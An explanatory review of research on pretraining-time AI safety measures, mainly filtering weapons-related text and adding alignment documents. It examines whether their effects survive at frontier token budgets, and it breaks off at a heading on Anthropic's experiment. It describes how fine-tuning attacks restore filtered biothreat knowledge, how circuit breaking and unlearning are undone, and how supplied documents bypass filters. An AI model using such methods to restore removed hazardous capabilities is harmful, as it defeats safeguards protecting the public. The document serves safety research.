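# Whether pretraining-time safety interventions keep their effect at frontier token budgets

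## What is being asked, and how the effect of an intervention is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. Most safety work comes afterward, when developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests or add filters that block some questions and answers. A smaller group of safety measures changes the pretraining text. For example, a developer can delete documents about engineering pathogens so that the model never learns from them, or add documents meant to make the model behave well.

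Researchers have tried both kinds of intervention in open experiments and found large effects. But their models were much smaller than those sold by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were trained on a small fraction of the text. It is an open question whether the effects carry over to frontier models, the largest and most capable of the day. The question is hard to answer partly because "the effect holds" has at least four meanings, and an experiment can settle one while providing little evidence about the rest.

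### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the true next token a higher probability. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The token budget is the total number of tokens processed during pretraining, counting repeats.

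Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually switch to selected data, with more science, code and question-answering, and lower the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to finish the run. This phase is called midtraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe a series of "annealing-style phases", and other papers use "annealing" or "cooldown" for much the same thing. Midtraining brings in a second corpus, so a developer who filters only the main one may still train the model on the kind of data the filter was meant to remove.

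Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations; preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely; and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a test, such as getting a mathematics problem right. Post-training used to be light compared with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Anything that pretraining put into a model, or kept out of it, therefore now has to withstand more later training.

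A simple rule gives the cost of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derive the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to released models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones. Reinforcement learning needs extra terms because the model must first generate the answers it trains on, and *Understanding Reasoning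 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds these separately.

Very different runs can have the same C. A model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes about as much computation to train as one with 3.2 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens. The larger model has about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train it on far more tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 4,500 tokens per parameter. "Scale" can mean more parameters or more tokens, and a safety measure may not respond to both in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, so a larger model might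 learn more from each hazardous page that a filter missed. A longer run might contain more such pages.

### Removing text, and adding or rewriting it

Hazardous-data filtering removes text from the pretraining data and aims to prevent the model from ever acquiring the hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons). The strictest version of their filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms.

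Developers can intervene for safety during pretraining by adding text to the training data or rewriting text already in it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of news articles, textbook chapters, stories and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They added these to the training data, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as passages that explain the harm, and the worst of them as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request.

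Filtering mostly targets what a model knows, while added text mostly targets what it tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why filtering seems to work well against specialised scientific knowledge but rather poorly against toxic language. In their view, a model can learn a precise fact only from the small set of documents that contain it, whereas learning to be rude doesn't depend on any particular document. This suggests that the two families would fail differently at scale. Filtering would fail because hazardous text remains in the corpus, and added text would fail because it is diluted or because later training counteracts it.

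### Why developers would want to act so early

Mistakes cost the most in pretraining, and a developer who finds a flaw in a filter afterwards faces an expensive restart. The main argument for intervening at this stage anyway is that the alternative, unlearning, has worked badly. Unlearning is further training that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to sets of facts that have little to do with one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. Learning the year of one event should not teach a model the year of another, so if unlearning had erased the knowledge, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining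 should have stayed low. Retraining brought back 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning, which shows that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that contains none of it, so an attacker does not even need relevant facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. On behaviour, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, point to evidence that safety training after pretraining often changes only the first few tokens of a response, and that ordinary fine-tuning can erode its effect.

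All this counts more against late interventions than for early ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected to filtering in *The WMDP Benchmark* because users could put the hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning. The objection looks right for at least one kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering was relatively easy to reverse in networks trained on protein data instead of ordinary prose. Researchers need to measure case by case how much harder it is to put knowledge back than to uncover knowledge that is still in the model.

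### Matched runs and the two domains

To say what an intervention did, one needs to know what the model would have been like without it. Researchers get at this with matched runs, training runs that differ only in the intervention. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same architecture, 6.9 billion parameters, and the same 550 billion tokens. Filtering leaves less text, so the filtered models went through slightly more than one pass of what remained to make up the number. (The match is therefore in total tokens and not in distinct ones, a small difference here that would grow if a filter removed a large share of the corpus.)

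Studies of behaviour also need to give every model the same post-training, since post-training shapes behaviour too. Tice and colleagues put all their model variants through identical fine-tuning and preference training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, holds the data and post-training fixed and varies only the stage at which the reflections are introduced. Without these controls, comparing two companies' models, or one company's old and new models, reveals almost nothing about a filter's effect, because so much else differs.

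An intervention against knowledge also needs a boundary between the forget domain, which it should keep out of the model, and the retain domain, which it should leave intact. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain and treated biology as the closest part of the retain domain. The choice of neighbour matters because almost any filter will leave history and law intact, but a virology filter might also ruin a model's knowledge of cell biology, and a general benchmark could easily hide that damage.

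### What researchers measure

The most basic measure is loss on held-out text, meaning text that the model never saw in training. For a passage of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. Lower is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. If filtering raises the loss on medical papers by 0.1, the filtered model gives the true tokens roughly 10% less probability on average.

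Loss has two big advantages. It changes smoothly, so it picks up differences in small models that would score no better than chance on an exam. It also falls predictably as computation grows, so researchers can translate a gap in loss into a compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model on the forget domain. But loss has no direct link to anything a person might do with the model. Rathi and Radford were also concerned that one version of their method acts directly on the loss by switching off learning on individual medical tokens, so they also gave their largest models exam questions and free-form medical questions.

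Researchers usually measure weapons-related knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues built it from 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% and only accuracy above that indicates knowledge. The questions deliberately avoid the most sensitive material and cover its precursors, its components and closely related topics instead. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they caution that a high-scoring model may still be unable to put the pieces together.

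A score above chance also doesn't necessarily show that a model knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that a test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. A model that scores 40% may know some virology, or it may be using patterns in how people write exam questions. To address this, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left a subset of 868. They also ran 1,076 questions in a format where the model assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the options side by side.

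The common measure of behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get a harmful response that an evaluator counts as successful. This rate depends heavily on the evaluator. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and ran eight evaluators from them on the same responses. For one attack on two models, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the evaluators gave different answers about which model was more vulnerable. Some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal, while others count only output that could plausibly do harm. So the difference between an attack success rate of 8% in one paper and 15% in another may come entirely from the evaluators. Comparing matched models with a single evaluator is more reliable, at least when the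 difference is large. All eight evaluators, for example, gave higher rates for a second, much stronger attack. Tice and colleagues avoid having to judge free text by giving the model a scenario with two possible actions and counting how often it picks the misaligned one, but a model may not act the way it answers a questionnaire.

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore what a safeguard removed. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tune each filtered model on forget-domain text and count the tokens until its loss equals that of the matched unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues instead fix the size of the attack, at up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and measure how much knowledge returns. Both results depend on how well the researchers attack their own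 model, and a more skilled attacker could need less training to restore the same knowledge.

### Four things that "it holds" can mean

One question is whether a filtered model still differs from an unfiltered one of the same size. This difference is the relative effect, and it is what matched runs measure best. If it vanished in larger models, few questions about the intervention would remain.

One can also ask whether the absolute level of dangerous capability is still low. This is what a government or a worried biologist would care about, and the answer can differ from the answer to whether the intervention keeps its effect. Suppose a developer trains a small and a large model, each with and without a filter, and gives them a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. Suppose also that experts consider a model worrying once it scores above 50%. All the numbers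 in this example are invented.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Large model | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

By the relative measure, the filter works better at the larger size, since the difference has grown from 15 points to 25. But the large filtered model is above the threshold and scores higher than the small unfiltered model. A paper could truthfully report that filtering improves with scale even though the filter failed at its purpose.

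Tamper resistance has the same ambiguity when the target is the matched unfiltered model's score. An attacker might need a lot of fine-tuning to raise the large filtered model from 60% to 85%, but none to reach 50%, since the model already scores above that.

Small experiments provide little evidence about the absolute level, because even their unfiltered models know so little. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until their unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology part of WMDP. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 61% and 71% on the cybersecurity part, and none of them is at today's frontier. WMDP is of limited use for models with high scores, because a high score does not establish danger. Assessing the absolute level in a frontier model requires harder tests of what the model can help someone do.

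A separate question is whether the effect survives later training, which may be the developer's own post-training or an attacker's fine-tuning. The developer may undo the safeguard by accident, through a large amount of training on other things. An attacker deliberately tries to restore the missing knowledge or the unwanted behaviour, usually with a much smaller budget. Sam and colleagues therefore measure attack success in the base model, after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and responses), and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

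Finally, it may not matter what a model knows if it can look things up. Commercial assistants come with web search, so a model can read a paper it never saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions on biothreat topics, each written so that a non-expert could answer it easily using the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much, which makes the result less worrying. This is probably less reassuring as models improve, because a strong model can find, combine and explain papers that a novice could not. However, a company that runs its model on its own servers could make use of this ability by giving only vetted researchers access to a library of sensitive papers. A developer that releases the weights cannot restrict access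 this way, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the right document.

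## How far apart published experiments and frontier training runs are

The experiments that compare matched models all use models much smaller than frontier models. How much smaller depends on whether one counts parameters or training computation. The largest experiment used models with almost as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released for general use in 2025. But it took about 1,700 times less computation than training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

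### The published runs

The table below gives the largest run from each of six studies, followed by three released models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained filtered models at seven sizes, alongside models that used their own method, which confines each hazardous subject to a small module the developer can switch off. Among the released models, Qwen3-8B is small but was trained on a great deal of text. Llama 3.1 405B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) are large, and their developers published both the size and the token count. Newer models have overtaken all three, so the table probably understates the gap to today's frontier.

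| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations | What grew between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion | 20 | 4 × 10²⁰ | parameters and tokens together |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 100 billion | 20 | 3 × 10²¹ | parameters and tokens together |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 3 billion | 315 billion | 105 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | parameters only |
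| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 350 | 6 × 10²¹ | neither |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 billion | 500 billion | 170 | 9 × 10²¹ | both, tokens faster |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 80 | 2.3 × 10²² | neither |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active, 1 trillion in all | 15.5 trillion | 480 (active) | 3 × 10²⁴ | |
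| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | |

The operations in every row are calculated as 6 × N × D so that the rows are comparable, but the number the hardware performed can differ. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 3.14 × 10²². Most of the excess over 6 comes from discarding intermediate results to save memory and recomputing them when needed. Rathi and Radford describe their models as compute-optimal, so the token count in their row is 20 times the parameter count. In the protein models a token is a single amino acid, so 315 billion tokens are only loosely comparable to 315 billion pieces of words.

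Llama 3.1 405B has 59 times as many parameters as the model O'Brien and colleagues trained and used 28 times as many training tokens, which together mean about 1,700 times as much computation. It used about 95,000 times as much computation as Rathi and Radford's largest model. The gap is even larger for some closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 22,000 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' run.

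Kimi K2 is harder to compare because it has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. It has about 150 times as many parameters as the model of O'Brien and colleagues, but does less than five times as much computation per token. The total may matter more for a filter, since whatever a model learns from a missed page has to be stored in its parameters. There is little evidence either way, because O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues all used dense networks, which use every parameter for every token.

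Small models can also have large token budgets. *The Metis-1.6 Technical Report* (2026), on two small language models built by one researcher, reports that their 1.02 trillion training tokens are roughly a twelfth of the median among comparison models with disclosed token counts. That makes the median about 12 trillion, or 22 times what O'Brien and colleagues used.

Published experiments do not always use fewer training tokens per parameter than frontier runs. The 7-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues got about twice as many as the flagship Llama 3.1 405B, which got 39. The gap is much larger with Qwen3-8B, a released model of similar size to the experiment, which got 56 times as many tokens per parameter.

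Roland and colleagues trained models ranging from 50 million parameters and about a billion tokens to 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a factor of about 10,000 in computation. Llama 3.1 405B used about 12,600 times as much computation as their largest model, so extending their trend that far means extrapolating, on a logarithmic scale, over slightly more than the whole range they measured. The trend is also least certain at its upper end, where the extrapolation starts, because they trained three copies of each smaller model but only one at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion.

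### Parameters and tokens can pull in different directions

Rathi and Radford kept the number of training tokens at about 20 times the number of parameters, as did Roland and colleagues. Under that rule, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the computation. This is a sensible choice because it compares models that each make good use of their computation, but the results cover only one ratio of tokens to parameters, and developers could choose others.

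A toy formula makes the problem concrete. Suppose the effect E of a filter, in percentage points, depends on both quantities:

E = a × ln N + b × ln D + constant

On the compute-optimal line, D = 20N, so ln D rises as fast as ln N, and E rises by a + b for each unit of ln N. Experiments on that line can measure the sum a + b, but not a or b separately. As an invented example, if a is 3 and b is −1, perhaps because a longer run brings in more hazardous pages that the filter missed, the effect grows by 2 points per unit of ln N along the line. But if a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3-8B got, instead of the compute-optimal 160 billion, that is 225 times as much text, and the effect shrinks by ln 225, or about 5.4 points. In reality, b could just as well be positive, and the published trends on text would look the same in either case.

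The protein models come closest to pulling the two apart. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, every model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters got the same 315 billion tokens. Differences between the sizes therefore can't come from the amount of data, which makes this a measurement of something like a. (Tokens per parameter still changed, from about 39,000 in the smallest model to 105 in the largest. With N and D there are only two dials, and turning one always moves the ratio.)

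The same experiment comes closest to measuring b. The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models at snapshots during training. At 650 million parameters, the gap in loss on viral proteins widened at every snapshot up to the end of the run, while the loss on other proteins rose by less than 0.006. They saw the same trend at 3 billion parameters and inferred that longer training would strengthen the effect.

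This is encouraging, but I would not assume it holds for web text without a test there. The researchers could look up in a database which proteins come from viruses, so their filter probably missed very little. The concern with long runs on web text is the material a filter misses. Their models also trained on the same proteins at least six times, since the corpus had about 49.5 million sequences, each cut at 1,024 tokens, which makes at most 51 billion tokens in a run of 315 billion. A longer run on web text could add new documents, some of them hazardous.

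The experiments on behaviour also don't separate the effect of model size from that of token count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. The advantage of starting early was greater in the larger setting, but parameters had increased 1.8-fold, tokens 5-fold and tokens per parameter 2.8-fold, and two points can't show which increase was responsible. Sam and colleagues started the intervention after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. In a run of 600 billion tokens, this changes how many the intervention covers (600, 480 or 240 billion) but not the length of the run.

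None of these studies trained a matched pair of text models at one size on both a small token budget and one many times larger. Part of this work would take little compute, because O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models. Anyone could use these to track the gap between filtered and unfiltered models during training. That would cover budgets up to 80 tokens per parameter, but not those between 80 and 4,500.

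### Repetition, synthetic text and post-training

Two runs with the same N and D can still differ in how often they repeat data, which can affect how well a safety measure works. A budget of 15 trillion tokens may be 15 trillion unique tokens or 5 trillion repeated three times. In the second case, the model trains three times on any hazardous page that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues went through their data once, and O'Brien and colleagues only slightly more than once, so their results provide little evidence about repetition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* varies repetition for the added text. One version of the model sees each reflection once, early or late, and another sees it during the main run and again in midtraining.

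The share of synthetic text also differs. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that it used earlier models to write trillions of the tokens for Qwen3. This could undermine a filter in a way that small experiments on web text would miss. If the model that writes the new text was trained on hazardous material, it could put some of that material back into a corpus from which the developer had removed the original papers. A filter run after the synthetic text is added might catch it, though a filter built to recognise scientific papers may do worse on textbook passages and question-and-answer pairs.

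The safety reflections added in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* come to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the 500-billion-token run. In a run of 36 trillion tokens, the same reflections would make up less than 0.01%, and keeping the original share would take about 200 billion tokens of them. Researchers don't know whether the effect depends on the amount of added safety text or its share of the data, so it is unclear whether repeating the intervention at that scale would take 2.7 billion tokens or 72 times as many.

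The experiments differ most from frontier practice in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues did no formal instruction tuning, although about 20% of their midtraining data was instruction-following text. Roland and colleagues did none and say they don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between what their models know and don't know. Rathi and Radford tuned their largest models on 460,000 chat examples. The standard recipe in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses 300,000 single-turn conversations. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, that is 300 million tokens, or 0.06% of the pretraining budget.

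*The Metis-1.6 Technical Report* describes a lone researcher's model that had 805 billion tokens of pretraining followed by 200 billion of supervised fine-tuning, about 25% as many. Frontier developers also add reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A safeguard that survives a light round of fine-tuning has not been tested under comparable post-training.

### Why the gap exists

Matched runs are expensive, and the control run is usually useful only as a comparison. Each full run by O'Brien and colleagues used 128 Nvidia H100 chips for about five days, or 15,600 chip-hours, and their contract for all the pretraining runs was $476,000. They say they stopped at 550 billion tokens because of logistics and money. At the same efficiency, one run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 million chip-hours, and a matched pair would take twice that.

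Comparing several filters multiplies the cost of training again, because each filter needs its own run. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions of a model, each with different knowledge, and filtering required five runs. They call this prohibitively costly at frontier scale, so they developed an alternative. Other groups cut costs. The protein researchers trained each model only once and stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models they were imitating.

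Cost explains the gap in parameters better than the gap in tokens. The larger of the two models in *The Metis-1.6 Technical Report* has 10.2 billion parameters but uses only 1.18 billion of them at a time, and it processes each token twice. Training it on 1.02 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.4 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues used more computation than that on little more than half as many tokens. Text is also plentiful, since Essential-Web, a public corpus released in 2025, contains 24 trillion tokens. A group with the budget of O'Brien and colleagues could have tested a much smaller model on several trillion tokens, but the unfiltered version of that model might have learned too little biology for a filter to make a measurable difference.

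Money can't be the whole explanation, because the companies that train frontier models already have the chips and the data. Rathi works at Anthropic, and Anthropic provided computing support for the scaling experiments of Roland and colleagues, yet both studies stop at 5 billion parameters or below. Outsiders mostly lack information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training computation and how it had put together the data, citing competition and safety. Developers of open-weight models often state a token count, but without the text itself, nobody outside the company can remove the hazardous part and train the model again.

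Even researchers who publish openly have safety reasons to withhold some material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the documents their filter had removed, and the protein researchers withheld their model weights, their filtered and withheld data, and their fine-tuning code. The documents a good filter removes would be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. A company that ran a matched comparison at full scale would face the same problem, and might publish the result without the details others would need to check it.

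## Two experiments that removed weapons-related text before training

In August 2025 two teams published matched comparisons of language models trained with and without text about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, described their filter, models and scores in detail, and revised the paper for a conference in 2026. A team at Anthropic published a much shorter account that omitted most of the numbers about its models. Both filters lowered WMDP scores without clear damage to the models' other capabilities. One filter lowered them much more than the other, but much of that difference comes from how the teams measured the drop.

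### A word list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had to search more than 400 million documents, too many for a large model to read, so they built a two-stage filter. The first stage uses little compute and clears most documents, and the second uses more compute to check the rest.

The test that needs less compute is a blocklist of technical terms. The WMDP team had collected 24,453 biology papers on sensitive subjects, including those used to write the benchmark's questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of these to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked it for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They used the same model to discard terms unrelated to biological risk. They then kept only terms for which at least 40% of the occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in sensitive papers. This left 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses"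 (the family that includes Ebola) to "bioinformatics".

A document containing two or more of the terms can go on to the second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT-Large. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a Llama model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. They also set a very low threshold, removing a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

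The paper concentrates on two versions of the filter. The Strong Filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The Weak Filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The names are a little misleading, since both filters removed the same documents from the first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

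Under the Weak Filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the midtraining data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were largely harmless scientific documents that used the vocabulary of virology or medicine. They wanted to keep the share of scientific text about the same, so that the model would lose the sensitive papers without seeing less biology overall.

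Building the two-stage filter and running it on both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the computation for training one model. The Weak Filter took 0.61%. About 70% of the two-stage filter's computation went to one-off preparation, mostly having Llama write and label training examples for the classifier. The rest, about 0.25% of training computation, went to running the classifier over the flagged documents, and this part depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained. Running the same classifier for a corpus as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, which is 28 times the size of this one, would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than 0.01% of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so computation is no obstacle to filtering at frontier scale.

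Accuracy is harder to judge. On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few random documents that both the blocklist and the classifier had rejected, and found a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from copying. They deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

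The recall figure is less informative about web text than it seems, because the web pages in the test set came from documents the blocklist had already flagged. The test therefore could not reveal pages the blocklist had missed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been a huge amount of work. They infer that recall was high from the filtered models' low WMDP scores. That inference is reasonable for a run of 550 billion tokens, but it doesn't provide the recall figure needed to estimate how much hazardous text would get through the filter in a run of 15 trillion.

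### What the filtered models knew

All scores in the table are accuracies. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and university subjects. Guessing gives 25% on both MMLU and WMDP. The last row shows the average score on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| | Unfiltered | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
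| The 405 that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 questions scored without showing the options together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The clearest result is in the fourth row, where both filtered models score at about chance and the unfiltered model scores about 11 points above it. On 1,076 questions, a guesser's score would typically vary by about 1.3 points in either direction, so 26.8% is not reliably different from 25%.

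The differences between the two filters are too small to support a firm conclusion. The Weak Filter does slightly better on the 868 harder questions, and the Strong Filter does slightly better on the other WMDP rows. O'Brien and colleagues report slightly different scores for the same model on the same questions (from 43.0% to 43.6% for the unfiltered model), and they trained only one model per filter. They still prefer the Weak Filter, because the Strong Filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the Weak Filter hardly lowered it. The higher general average under the Weak Filter comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team gave the models unrelated extra training, so the higher average is not evidence that filtering improves a model.

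Filtering out exam questions about viruses also removes practice at multiple-choice tests, which could explain the filtered models' lower scores. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice examples screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the difference between them stayed at about 10 points, so lack of practice explains little or none of the gap.

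### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes over the sensitive papers that the WMDP questions came from. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining budget. They repeated the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights.

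Scores rose for all the models, but the filtered ones still finished well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject, held up much less well. A small amount of fine-tuning brought unfiltered models protected this way back to the level of the unprotected one. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not selected for sensitive biology, quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This fits the idea that post-training hides knowledge while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

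In the 2026 version, O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether documents the filter had removed would restore more than the WMDP papers used in the main attack. They used 80,000 of the midtraining documents that their classifier scored as most hazardous. After 150 million tokens of each, the WMDP papers had raised scores more. The main attack was therefore a demanding test on this benchmark, though an attacker with everything the filter removed might do better than one with only those 80,000 documents.

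O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not many. They call their models tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, because they expect enough good data to restore the knowledge. They hope an attacker will lack the data rather than the computation. Creating WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000, and text with genuinely dangerous information should be harder to assemble. By comparison, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 for someone who already has the text, although the computation needed grew with model size in the protein models.

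In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models and argue that their apparent resistance to fine-tuning may not come from the filtering. If they are right, the low scores measured before any attack are still valid, but we can't assume that larger filtered models would be similarly hard to retrain.

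### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. On the 1,000 biothreat questions that O'Brien and colleagues wrote, these models scored close to chance on their own, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. A filtered model with circuit breaking added mostly failed to answer even with the abstract, unless an attacker had fine-tuned it first.

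A larger token budget can't fix this, because the filter only changes the training data and the model is given the abstract after training. To use the abstract, the model must be able to read a technical passage and draw a conclusion from it. Models learn this skill from the whole corpus, including the chemistry, medicine and ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep, and they usually get better at it with more training. So if anything, the problem grows with scale, even if the filter catches every hazardous document.

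The open-book test was easy because a single short abstract always contained the answer. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many documents, some of them wrong or contradictory, and practical details that the documents leave out. An unfiltered model might have a larger advantage there because it could supply missing details from its training. The small difference that remained between the models in the open-book test may reflect this. The experiment shows that a filtered model can use a text it is given, but not that it would be as useful as an unfiltered model when both have access to many documents.

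The lead author no longer accepts the team's 2025 argument that someone who can find the right paper hardly needs the model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that he based his thinking too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He points out that he knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, a person who already has the papers could get a lot of help from a capable model. He does not withdraw any of the measurements, but he now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and he considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

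### Anthropic's experiment

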